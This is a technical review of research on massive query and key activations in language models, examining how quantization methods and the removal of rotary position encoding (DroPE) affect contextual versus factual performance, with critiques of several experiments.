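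Conflict tests could supply the missing comparison with little work. Pythia-2.8B, whose weights are public, gave the false capital in 29% of 2,000 prompts, or about 580 answers. An experimenter could keep the countries whose capital the model knows, sort the answers by the city named, and record the large query entries at the last prompt token and the keys they are multiplied with. The experimenter could then compute an AUROC for this signal, for attention mass, and for the country's popularity, all on the same answers.

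The layer matters for this measurement. Massive values are present from the first layer, whereas the logit lens separates the two answers only in the second half of the network. An early-layer difference in size would need a careful check, since it could reflect the name of the country or the phrasing of the question. (The logit lens can miss information that a layer stores in another form, so early layers are not ruled out.)

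A difference could also come from the contradiction itself. If large entries grew whenever a prompt contradicted the model's memory, they might separate the two groups of answers in a conflict test but still fail to indicate whether the model used a prompt that agrees with its memory. Facts about invented countries would help detect this, because the model has to take them from the prompt and they contradict nothing in its memory.

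## Compressing the model with and without protection for large entries

Engineers often compress language models through quantization, which stores their numbers with fewer bits. This saves memory but slightly changes almost every number. Jin and colleagues used quantization as a further test of massive values. They compared three quantization methods and concluded that a method without special protection for large entries damages the use of context but leaves factual recall intact.

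### How one large entry coarsens the scale

Models usually store each number with 16 bits. With 4 bits, only 16 different numbers are available. Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *SmoothQuant*, describe a common scheme, in which the largest entry of a group sets the step size and every entry moves to the nearest multiple of that step:

$$\Delta = \frac{\max|x|}{2^{N-1} - 1},$$

where $N$ is the number of bits. With 4 bits, the multiples run from −7 to 7. The table shows a group of four entries, first with a largest entry of 2.1 and then with 21 in its place.

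| Entries | Bits | Step | Entries after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, −0.8, 1.3, 2.1 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.6, −0.9, 1.2, 2.1 |
| 0.5, −0.8, 1.3, 21 | 4 | 3 | 0, 0, 0, 21 |
| 0.5, −0.8, 1.3, 21 | 8 | 0.165 | 0.50, −0.83, 1.32, 21 |

Rounding to 4 bits preserves the large entry exactly but turns its three neighbours into zeros. The overwriting experiments did the reverse, removing the large entry and leaving its neighbours unchanged. If a model fails after this kind of rounding, the cause may be the loss of the ordinary entries.

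Xiao and colleagues found that some entries in the inputs to a large model's layers are about 100 times larger than most others. Eight bits provide 256 levels, but if the whole matrix shares one step size, an ordinary coordinate can use only two or three of them. In OPT-66B, sharing one step size reduced average accuracy on four language tests from 69.5% to 33.1%. Because the large entries stay in the same coordinates for all tokens, giving each coordinate its own step size restored accuracy to 69.4%. But the fast multiplication routines on current chips can't use separate step sizes efficiently, so the method has to handle the large entries another way.

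### How SmoothQuant, AWQ and GPTQ treat large activations

SmoothQuant stores both weights and activations with 8 bits. Before rounding, it divides each input coordinate $j$ by a factor $s_j$ and multiplies the matching weights by the same factor, so the layer's output stays the same:

$$s_j = \frac{\max|X_j|^{\alpha}}{\max|W_j|^{1-\alpha}}.$$

Here $X_j$ is the input coordinate, $W_j$ is the weights that multiply it, and $\alpha$ is usually 0.5. If the input reaches 64 and the weights reach 1, the factor is 8, which brings both maxima to 8. An ordinary coordinate with both maxima at 1 doesn't change. The large input is then 8 times as large as the ordinary one instead of 64 times, but the weights have a wider range.

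*AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) rounds only the weights. An error of 0.05 in a weight changes the output by 0.05 if the input is 1, but by 1 if the input is 20. AWQ therefore scales up the weights that multiply large inputs and scales down those inputs to match. Doubling a weight usually leaves the step size of its group unchanged, so the rounding error is still about 0.05, but the input is now 10 instead of 20, which halves the error in the output.

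Lin and colleagues tested this idea on OPT-6.7B with 3-bit weights. Plain rounding raised perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. Keeping 1% of the weight channels at 16 bits brought it down to 11.39 when they chose the channels with the largest inputs, but only to 22.37 when they chose those with the largest weights. Doubling the weights in the 1% of channels with the largest inputs, with every channel at 3 bits, gave a perplexity of 11.92.

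GPTQ also rounds only the weights. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, choose the rounded matrix $\widehat{W}$ that keeps a layer's output on sample texts as close as possible to the original:

$$\min_{\widehat{W}} \|WX - \widehat{W}X\|_2^2.$$

GPTQ rounds the weights one column at a time and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate. If two input coordinates are always equal and rounding raises the weight on the first by 0.1, lowering the weight on the second by 0.1 cancels the error. *REAL-Q* (2026) credits GPTQ with establishing the dominant procedure for compressing models layer by layer after training.

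Jin and colleagues describe GPTQ as a method that does not specifically protect massive values. It has no separate step for them but does take large inputs into account. An error in a single weight adds to the total error GPTQ minimizes in proportion to the square of the input, so the same weight error adds a hundred times as much when the input is ten times larger.

AWQ and SmoothQuant do not specifically protect massive values in the queries and keys either. Both methods rescale coordinates of the normalised residual stream before multiplication by $W_Q$ and $W_K$, but the massive values appear only after that multiplication. The rescaling leaves the queries and keys unchanged. SmoothQuant, as Xiao and colleagues designed it, also rounds the queries and keys to 8 bits before multiplying them together, whereas AWQ and GPTQ leave them at 16 bits. If protecting the query and key entries themselves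 were decisive, SmoothQuant would have no obvious advantage over GPTQ.

### The comparison on Llama3-8B

Jin and colleagues applied the three methods to Llama3-8B and reported accuracy relative to a normal level. With GPTQ, accuracy fell to about 75% of that level on GSM8K and AQUA but stayed close to it on Cities, Sports and Celebrity. AWQ and SmoothQuant performed well on both kinds of task. If the normal level is the uncompressed model's score, GPTQ lowered GSM8K from 76.9% to about 58% and AQUA from 53.5% to about 40%. Overwriting the largest entries had lowered GSM8K to 4.0% and AQUA to 9.7%.

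Jin and colleagues take this as additional evidence that massive values matter for contextual knowledge. Their account predicts this pattern, and comparing AWQ with GPTQ is reasonable because both round only the weights. The comparison with SmoothQuant is harder to interpret. Their description of the experiment does not give the number of bits. If they used 8 bits for SmoothQuant and 4 for GPTQ, as is common, GPTQ's step size for the same range would be 18 times larger. That could explain GPTQ's lower scores even if both methods treated large entries the same way.

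The relative scale also makes losses on yes/no questions look small, because it does not correct for guessing. A chance-corrected loss of 25% would appear as 75% of normal accuracy on GSM8K but 88% on Sports.

All three methods compress the value matrices and feed-forward blocks as well as the query and key matrices. In Llama3-8B, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ contain only about a tenth of the weights in the transformer layers, so most of the rounding takes place elsewhere. An experimenter could apply GPTQ to these two matrices alone, then to everything except them, and compare how much performance drops on each task.

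The sample texts could also matter. Lin and colleagues warn that GPTQ may fit its sample texts too closely and distort what the model learned about other kinds of text. If Jin and colleagues used ordinary web pages as samples, this overfitting could hurt performance on mathematics problems more than on short statements about cities.

### Arithmetic and loss of precision

GSM8K and AQUA, the tasks Jin and colleagues single out, require several steps of calculation. As in the overwriting experiments, errors that are equally likely at every step do more harm to tasks with more steps. If each step fails 5.6% of the time, the model solves a five-step problem 75% as often as before, but still answers a one-step yes/no question correctly 97% of the time.

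Other research also suggests that compression harms harder reasoning more. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) sorted MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, into five levels of difficulty. With 4-bit weights, activations and cache, a 14-billion-parameter model performed about as well overall as the original but lost more than two percentage points at the hardest level. The models also write longer answers to harder problems, so small errors have more chances to accumulate.

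*Quantization Meets Reasoning* (May 2025) found an average decline of 7.16% on GSM8K and 15.18% on the harder MATH benchmark, with larger losses in smaller models. All these problems supply their quantities in the prompt, so a division between context and memory does not explain why the decline on MATH was about twice as large.

A January paper with almost the same title, *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025), tested AWQ and GPTQ on Llama-3 models and reported an average loss of 11.31% on MATH and a maximum of 32.39%. AWQ's protection for large inputs therefore does not make a model safe on mathematics in general. The compressed models recovered after three minutes of fine-tuning on 545 examples. (The two papers may be versions of the same work, so they should not count as independent evidence.)

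These studies cover only mathematics. An experimenter could separate the effect of the number of steps from that of the information's source by compressing a model and testing it on long calculations from memorised facts and one-step questions about a passage. MMLU would also be useful, because Wu and colleagues found that removing retrieval heads ruined the answers only when the model reasoned in writing.

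### Compressing stored keys and value vectors

A more direct test is to compress the cache of key and value vectors. *KIVI* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) examined the caches of Llama-2-13B and Falcon-7B and found very large magnitudes in a few fixed key coordinates, but no obvious pattern of this kind in the value vectors. *KVQuant* (2024) reports similar results for LLaMA-7B. These findings fit the maps of massive values, but the evidence is not wholly independent because Zirui Liu co-wrote both *KIVI* and the paper by Jin and colleagues.

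*KVQuant* reports that the value vectors also have some large coordinates and tokens, but these are less extreme than the large key coordinates. It also finds that the sizes of the large key coordinates become less consistent after RoPE, whereas Jin and colleagues saw no significant difference. Text length may explain this disagreement. In a head with 128 coordinates, pair 46 turns by about 6 degrees over 75 tokens, roughly the length of the problem that Jin and colleagues used for their maps. Over the 2,000 tokens of the *KVQuant* sample, it turns by about 153 degrees.

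Both papers use the pattern to choose which numbers share a step size. The usual method groups different coordinates of one token, so a large key coordinate increases the step size for the others. Liu and colleagues group the entries of one key coordinate across 32 tokens. Their rounding starts from the smallest entry in the group, so the step size depends on how much the entries vary, not their typical size. With 2 bits, a coordinate that ranges from 19.5 to 20.5 gets four levels a third of a unit apart. If an entry of 20 is grouped with entries between −1 and 1 from the same token, the levels are −1, 6, 13 and 20, and all the smaller entries are rounded to −1.

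In Llama-2-13B, this change reduced the relative error in the attention weights from 47.0 to 9.6. For value vectors, grouping by token works much better, even though they have no strong pattern across coordinates. A head's output depends mainly on the few tokens that receive most of its attention, and giving each token its own scale prevents errors in the other tokens from spreading to those few.

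Liu and colleagues also measured performance on three tasks that allow a rough comparison between using context and using memory. CoQA asks questions about a passage in the prompt, TruthfulQA depends mainly on stored knowledge, and GSM8K requires multi-step arithmetic. These results are for Mistral-7B, and all the compressed versions use a separate scale for each token's value vectors.

| Storage of keys and value vectors | CoQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
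|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 67.4 | 30.5 | 38.4 |
| 2 bits, keys grouped by token | 54.6 | 25.9 | 5.0 |
| 2 bits, keys grouped by coordinate | 61.7 | 29.6 | 26.5 |
| The same, with recent tokens kept at 16 bits | 66.4 | 32.2 | 36.0 |

(The TruthfulQA score measures word overlap with reference answers. The other two are accuracies in percent.)

The second and third rows differ only in how they treat the keys. Switching from grouping by coordinate to grouping by token lowers CoQA by 12%, TruthfulQA by 13% and GSM8K by 81%. Llama-2-13B has roughly similar losses of 17%, 13% and 63%. In Llama-2-7B, TruthfulQA falls more than CoQA, by 45% compared with 32%, and GSM8K falls by 86%. Poor treatment of large key coordinates thus harms multi-step arithmetic (GSM8K) far more than the other two tasks, but it does not consistently harm reading a passage (CoQA) more than answering from memory (TruthfulQA).

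The overwriting experiments lacked a control that damaged ordinary entries and kept the large ones in place, and these results also come close to providing one. Grouping by token keeps the largest entry of each group exact and coarsens its neighbours. GSM8K accuracy falls nearly as far as it did when Jin and colleagues overwrote the large entries, so a collapse on this task is weak evidence that the large entries carry the necessary information. The control is imperfect because 2-bit storage is coarse even for groups without a large entry, and because the experiment left the queries unchanged.

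Mistral-7B still scores 31% below its original GSM8K score when the keys are grouped by coordinate. Keeping up to 128 recent tokens in the cache at 16 bits removes most of this loss. On GSM8K, these tokens include the model's own written steps. With this addition, models could also still find a needle in a long text. The same needle test with keys grouped by token is missing, and it would be informative because it requires precise reading of the prompt but no arithmetic.

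Yes/no questions would be a poor addition to these tests. The finished KIVI method processes the prompt with exact key and value vectors and compresses only the stored copies. Compression therefore doesn't affect the first token of the answer, so factual questions with one-word answers would appear robust whatever it did to the cache. Liu and colleagues left out tests such as MMLU for a similar reason.

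The first token of the prompt needs more precision than the others. *KVQuant* attributes this to the token's role as an attention sink, and keeping this token at 16 bits improves perplexity, especially with 2-bit storage. Some of the damage from compression may come from disturbing the sink and have little to do with the prompt's content.

*KVQuant* also provides evidence on whether the size of key entries could reveal context use. It uses sample texts to set the scale for each key coordinate in advance, and applies that scale before RoPE. With 3 bits and separate storage for the most extreme 1% of numbers, perplexity rises by less than 0.1 on two collections of new text. The range of a key coordinate must therefore be largely predictable before the model sees the prompt. Within that range, key entries could still differ between answers from the prompt and answers from memory, but a measurement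 of overall size would probably miss the difference.

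## Removing rotary position encoding and testing again

Jin and colleagues argue that RoPE causes the concentration of massive values and that models need these values to use their context. If both claims hold for every model, removing RoPE should damage a model's use of its prompt. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) introduces DroPE, a method that deletes RoPE from a trained model and briefly retrains the model without it. Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues found that the converted models, which included Llama-2-7B, could retrieve information from longer texts than before. In *Massive Activations in DroPE* (2026), David Africa compared the large entries in the original and converted versions of Llama-2-7B.

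### Why RoPE limits the length of the prompt

Models with RoPE often fail on prompts longer than their training sequences. Gelberg and colleagues attribute this to the coordinate pairs that rotate slowly. In a 128-coordinate head trained on sequences of up to 4,096 tokens, the 18 slowest pairs never complete a full rotation, so a longer prompt turns them to angles that did not occur in training.

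The usual remedy is to slow the rotation. To double the context, the simplest method halves the speed of every pair. YaRN, a popular refinement, halves the speed of the slowest pairs but leaves the fastest almost unchanged. The angles then stay within the trained range, but the scores change at distances the model could already handle. For example, pair 50 of such a head normally turns by 86 degrees over 2,000 tokens, so arrows that start aligned contribute 7% of their maximum at that distance. At half speed, the pair turns by 43 degrees and the arrows contribute 73%, so a head that compares words through this pair gives the same two words a very different score.

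Gelberg and colleagues tested YaRN on texts up to twice the training length, without further training. Perplexity stayed level, but the model could not retrieve information from far back in the text. It did about as well as a model whose input they had cut to the training length. Stable perplexity is therefore poor evidence that a model is using its whole prompt.

Wu and colleagues, who built RoPE Profiler, attribute part of the problem to the fast pairs. They prove that, under certain conditions, once the context exceeds a certain length, a head cannot both separate neighbouring positions and keep its preferences between words stable. In their tests, poor separation of neighbouring positions was the main problem in retrieval tasks. Changing only the fast pairs, with no retraining, raised accuracy by up to 25 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so removing RoPE is one of several possible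 remedies.

### Training with RoPE and finishing without it

A model without RoPE can still represent token positions, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. If a head spreads its attention evenly, the first token receives half of the second token's attention but only 1% of the hundredth token's. The mixture of value vectors therefore depends on the token's position.

Learning to use this information is slow, however. Gelberg and colleagues explain why with a text that repeats a single token. Without position encoding, all the keys are identical, so token $i$ gives each available token a weight of exactly $1/i$, whatever $W_Q$ and $W_K$ contain. Changing these matrices has no effect on the output, and training gets no signal about how to improve them:

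$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_Q} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_K} = 0,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss. In real texts the tokens differ, but their embeddings start out as small random numbers that lie close together. Gelberg and colleagues prove that these differences also stay small in later layers at the start of training, which limits how fast heads can learn to prefer certain distances. With RoPE, the score changes with distance even between identical tokens, so $W_Q$ and $W_K$ receive a signal from the beginning.

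DroPE uses RoPE for this early stage and then removes it. In one experiment, Gelberg and colleagues trained models of about half a billion parameters on 16 billion tokens and removed RoPE at different times. A model that kept RoPE throughout reached a perplexity of 21.72. Removing it for the last 2 billion tokens gave 21.73, removing it halfway gave 22.42, and never using it gave 23.77.

They also converted existing models by removing the rotation from every layer and continuing to train at the original context length. SmolLM-360M, a small model trained on 600 billion tokens, recovered over 95% of its performance on short texts within 5 billion tokens. For Llama-2-7B, they used 20 billion tokens. Sakana AI's summary of the work, *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, states that conversion takes less than 1% of the original training for any model.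 But the paper gives 2% for the larger SmolLM-1.7B, and the shortest full run on SmolLM-360M used 5%.

The clearest retrieval results are for SmolLM-360M, which was trained on texts of 2,048 tokens. The table shows how often each version found a seven-digit number in a longer text, averaged over different positions of the number in the text.

| Method | 2 times the training length | 4 times | 8 times |
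|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE with NTK scaling | 29.8% | 14.4% | 7.2% |
| RoPE with YaRN | 48.3% | 25.6% | 12.2% |
| RoPE with LongRoPE2 | 44.2% | 26.2% | 16.5% |
| DroPE | 74.9% | 55.0% | 52.2% |

(The three RoPE methods all rescale the rotation speeds. Without rescaling, the model found nothing at twice the training length.)

DroPE raised Llama-2-7B's average score on three long-text question-answering and summarisation tasks from 20.0 to 26.1. The better of two rescaling methods raised it to 21.9.

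DroPE needs no training on long texts, but it does require rescaling the attention scores. Longer texts spread attention over more tokens, so Gelberg and colleagues multiply all scores by a factor slightly above one to keep the softmax selective. They choose the factor by minimising perplexity on separate texts of the target length. For SmolLM-360M at eight times the training length, it is about 1.21. They also added QK normalisation when they retrained this model, to keep training stable at a high learning rate, so a comparison of its large entries before and after DroPE would reflect both the removal of the position encoding and the added normalisation.

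### How a model could retrieve without RoPE

DroPE's success contradicts Jin and colleagues only if removing RoPE also removes the massive values. The values may remain, because the converted model starts retraining with the same $W_Q$ and $W_K$ that produced them.

Removing the rotation also hardly changes what most large entries do in a short prompt. Over 100 tokens, each of the 18 slowest pairs in Llama-2-7B turns by less than 8 degrees, so vectors that start aligned keep more than 99% of their contribution, compared with all of it when there is no rotation. The fast pairs change far more, and the heads that depend on them would need the most retraining. A converted model could therefore keep using its large slow entries much as before.

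The large entries that maintain attention sinks might also survive. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) rotated the first token's key as if the token stood at a random later position. In Llama-2-7B, the share of heads that gave this token more than 30% of their attention fell only from 93.1% to 92.7%. But their texts had only 64 tokens, over which the slow pairs turn by less than 5 degrees, so the experiment tested the fast pairs but barely changed the slow ones.

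Another experiment by Kiya and colleagues gives a better reason to expect sinks without RoPE. The first token of a text can attend only to itself. When they forced the sixteenth token to do the same, it became a sink in 84% of Llama-2-7B's heads, up from 0.7%. The effect was much weaker in Mistral-7B. The first token also attends only to itself in a DroPE model, so such a model probably keeps its sinks, and some large entries may still support them.

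### Fewer large entries in the converted Llama-2-7B

Africa counted massive values in both versions of Llama-2-7B, using the same ten texts and the threshold of five times the head's mean. The DroPE version had 39% fewer massive query coordinates (901) and 11% fewer massive key coordinates (about 1,332). The count for value vectors stayed the same within its margin of error.

Most massive values thus survived the removal of RoPE, which fits the view that they come from the learned weights. The queries lost more of them in nearly every layer, but the first layer gained some. Africa suggests that the first layer may have taken over more of the work of relating tokens by content.

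The smaller fall in the keys may have a simpler explanation. Without rotation, a constant key entry has no effect on the attention weights, whereas a constant query entry still can. Training then does not push the key entry to shrink, so it could remain large even though it no longer has any effect. Measuring how much the surviving key entries vary between tokens could test this explanation.

The counts don't show whether the remaining coordinates are the same ones as before, and some of the lost ones may have fallen just below the threshold.

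### Perplexity after zeroing every massive value

Africa then set all massive query and key coordinates to zero. Perplexity rose from 1.30 to 1,508.5 in the original model and from 1.49 to 22.7 in the DroPE model. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen coordinates barely affected either model.

He concludes that the original relies on massive values 82 times as much, because removing them raised its perplexity by 115,929% and the DroPE model's by 1,421%. This ratio exaggerates the difference, because perplexity grows exponentially with the loss. The loss rose by 7.1 in the original and 2.7 in the DroPE model, so the original's increase was 2.6 times as large. He also removed about a quarter fewer coordinates from the DroPE model, because fewer passed the threshold. The DroPE model still depends on its massive values, though less than the original does, since removing them damaged it severely,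 raising its perplexity 15-fold.

The starting perplexity of 1.30 is also a problem, because it means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 77%. Sun and colleagues measured a perplexity of 5.47 for the same model on encyclopedia articles, so Africa's texts must have been unusually easy to predict, perhaps because they were repetitive or the model had memorised them. The model could predict repetitive text by copying from the prompt and memorised text by recall, so a collapse on such texts does not show which ability it lost.

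Africa also reports the increase separately for literary, technical and repetitive text. In the original model, all three increases are between 115,800% and 116,100%. Figures this close are surprising for different kinds of writing, and knowing the starting perplexity for each kind would help explain them.

His significance tests give p-values as low as $10^{-87}$, but they provide little evidence about how general the result is. They compare ten runs that differ only in which random coordinates the control removes. Zeroing the massive values involves no chance, so its ten runs give identical perplexity, with a reported standard deviation of 0.0%, and count as only one observation. A test across texts would show whether the effect holds for other texts, and a general claim about DroPE would need several converted models.

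### Accuracy after overwriting one entry per head

For the task scores, Africa replaced the top massive coordinate of each head with a mean value, which is closer to what Jin and colleagues did. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the replacement.

| Task | Items | Llama-2-7B with RoPE | Llama-2-7B with DroPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey, 5 digits | 20 | 100 → 0 | 60 → 60 |
| IMDB | 100 | 44 → 5 | 30 → 15 |
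| Cities | 200 | 89.5 → 57.5 | 79.0 → 88.5 |
| Sports | 100 | 60 → 52 | 73 → 67 |

The passkey result is the most striking. After the same kind of overwriting, the original model found none of 20 passkeys and the DroPE model found 12. If both had the same true success rate, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 experiments, so the two models do respond differently to overwriting.

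However, 20 prompts are too few to show that the overwriting did not affect the DroPE model. A score of 12 out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 39% to 78%. If the overwriting had lowered the true accuracy from 60% to 45%, the model would still answer at least 12 of 20 new prompts correctly 13% of the time. The DroPE model had also failed on 8 of the 20 prompts before Africa changed anything, so the conversion itself seems to have weakened retrieval in this test.

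The IMDB results add little evidence, yet they make up half of Africa's average for contextual knowledge, with the 20 passkeys making up the other half. Both models score below 50% on IMDB even before the intervention, so they probably often failed to name a label. Africa used the base version of Llama-2-7B, which Meta had not trained to follow instructions. The further drop after the intervention may mean only that the models failed to name a label more often.

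On his averages, the original model loses 94.3% of its contextual performance and 24.5% of its factual performance, but the second figure is not corrected for guessing. With that correction, the losses are 81% on Cities and 80% on Sports, although the Sports figure is unreliable because the starting score was only 10 points above chance. Overwriting the large entries in this model therefore did not clearly leave stored knowledge intact. The difference from the passkey results may be due to how exact an answer each task requires.

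The DroPE model did better on Cities after the intervention. Africa suggests that the model's large entries are leftovers from training with RoPE that now interfere with recall. But its Sports score fell by 6 points, so recall did not improve on every test. The Cities score could also have risen because the model became less likely to say "yes". If half the statements are true, a model that accepts every true statement and 42% of the false ones scores 79%. If it accepts only 23% of the false ones, it scores 88.5%.

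The passkey and perplexity results can't be combined, because Africa removed every massive coordinate in the perplexity test but only one per head in the passkey test. Heads with two or three massive coordinates kept the others during the passkey test. His conclusion that the DroPE model retrieves without help from massive values therefore goes beyond the evidence. A direct test would zero every massive coordinate in both models and run several hundred passkey trials.

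### Extra training as another explanation

The two versions of Llama-2-7B differ in more than RoPE. The DroPE version was also trained on 20 billion more tokens, and that training alone might have reduced its dependence on the large entries.

Africa proposes that rotation makes these entries critical when the model runs. This is hard to reconcile with most of them being in slow pairs, which hardly rotate in a short prompt. Retraining is a more likely explanation, because it lets other coordinates take over part of their function.

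The missing control is a copy of Llama-2-7B that keeps RoPE and trains on the same 20 billion tokens. If that copy still failed every passkey test after the overwriting, removing RoPE would be necessary for the change. If it succeeded as often as the DroPE model, further training would be enough. Testing checkpoints from the retraining would also show whether dependence on the large entries falls before, during or after normal performance recovers.

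Africa calls the work a quick experiment and acknowledges that he studied only one model, compared only the start and end of the conversion, and has no detailed account of the mechanism. No independent group appears to have repeated the comparison.

### Retrieval by position and by content

Other research makes it more plausible that a model can change how it retrieves information when it loses RoPE. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) studies prompts that place objects in boxes and then ask which box holds a certain object. A model might find the answer by position, such as the object being third in the list, or by content, either matching the object's name or pointing directly to the answer.

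To tell the retrieval methods apart, they used a variant of patching, copying part of the residual stream from a run on a rearranged prompt into a run on the original. They designed the prompts so that each method would then lead to a different box. Across 29 such tasks, retrieval by position was the most common method in all 13 models that apply RoPE the same way in every layer. One of the content-based methods was the most common in all nine models that vary RoPE between layers or omit it from some.

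These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also examined three versions of a 665-million-parameter model that differ only in their attention design. The table shows the number of position-based answers per content-based answer.

| Design | Trained on 16,000-token texts | After extension to 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RoPE in all layers | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| The same, but half the layers see only nearby tokens | 0.40 | 0.27 |
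| The same, and the other half have no RoPE | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The shift in retrieval towards content came from removing RoPE in the layers that see the whole text, not from restricting other layers to nearby tokens. Without RoPE in those layers, the model was better at finding several items in a long text and at answering questions, but worse at telling similar keys apart.

Enouen and Galhotra did not measure massive values or test a DroPE model, but their result raises a difficulty for the idea that massive values mainly encode content. If that idea were right, a model that relies more on content should depend more on massive values, yet Africa's DroPE model seems to depend on them less. The two findings would be consistent if the large entries partly maintain a fixed offset, if retraining spreads the content over more coordinates, or if DroPE and the mixed designs retrieve in different ways.

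### What relearning would imply

The DroPE model is a briefly retrained copy of a model that could not find passkeys without its massive values. If larger tests confirm that the DroPE model can find them without these values, then the retraining gave it another way to do the task. The original's dependence on massive values would then be a result of how it was trained, since a model with the same layers and heads can use its context without them.

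This would refute the claim that using context always requires massive values. It would not refute the finding that Llama3-8B, Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B fail when Jin and colleagues overwrite their massive values, because one model can depend on a component that another does not need.

It would also rule out a universal scale for inferring context use from the number of large entries. The DroPE version of Llama-2-7B has 39% fewer massive query coordinates than the original, so an observer might conclude that it uses its prompt less. Its lower accuracy on Africa's short passkey test, 60% instead of 100%, is consistent with that conclusion, but it scores higher than the original on the long-text tasks of Gelberg and colleagues.

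The large query entries could still indicate context use within a single model. Even if the model does not need them, they could grow whenever it reads an answer from the prompt, and an observer could use that change without knowing its cause. An experimenter could run the false-capital test proposed for Pythia-2.8B on both versions of Llama-2-7B. If the size of these entries separated the two kinds of answer in the original but not in the DroPE version, users would have to revalidate the signal after every substantial retraining.
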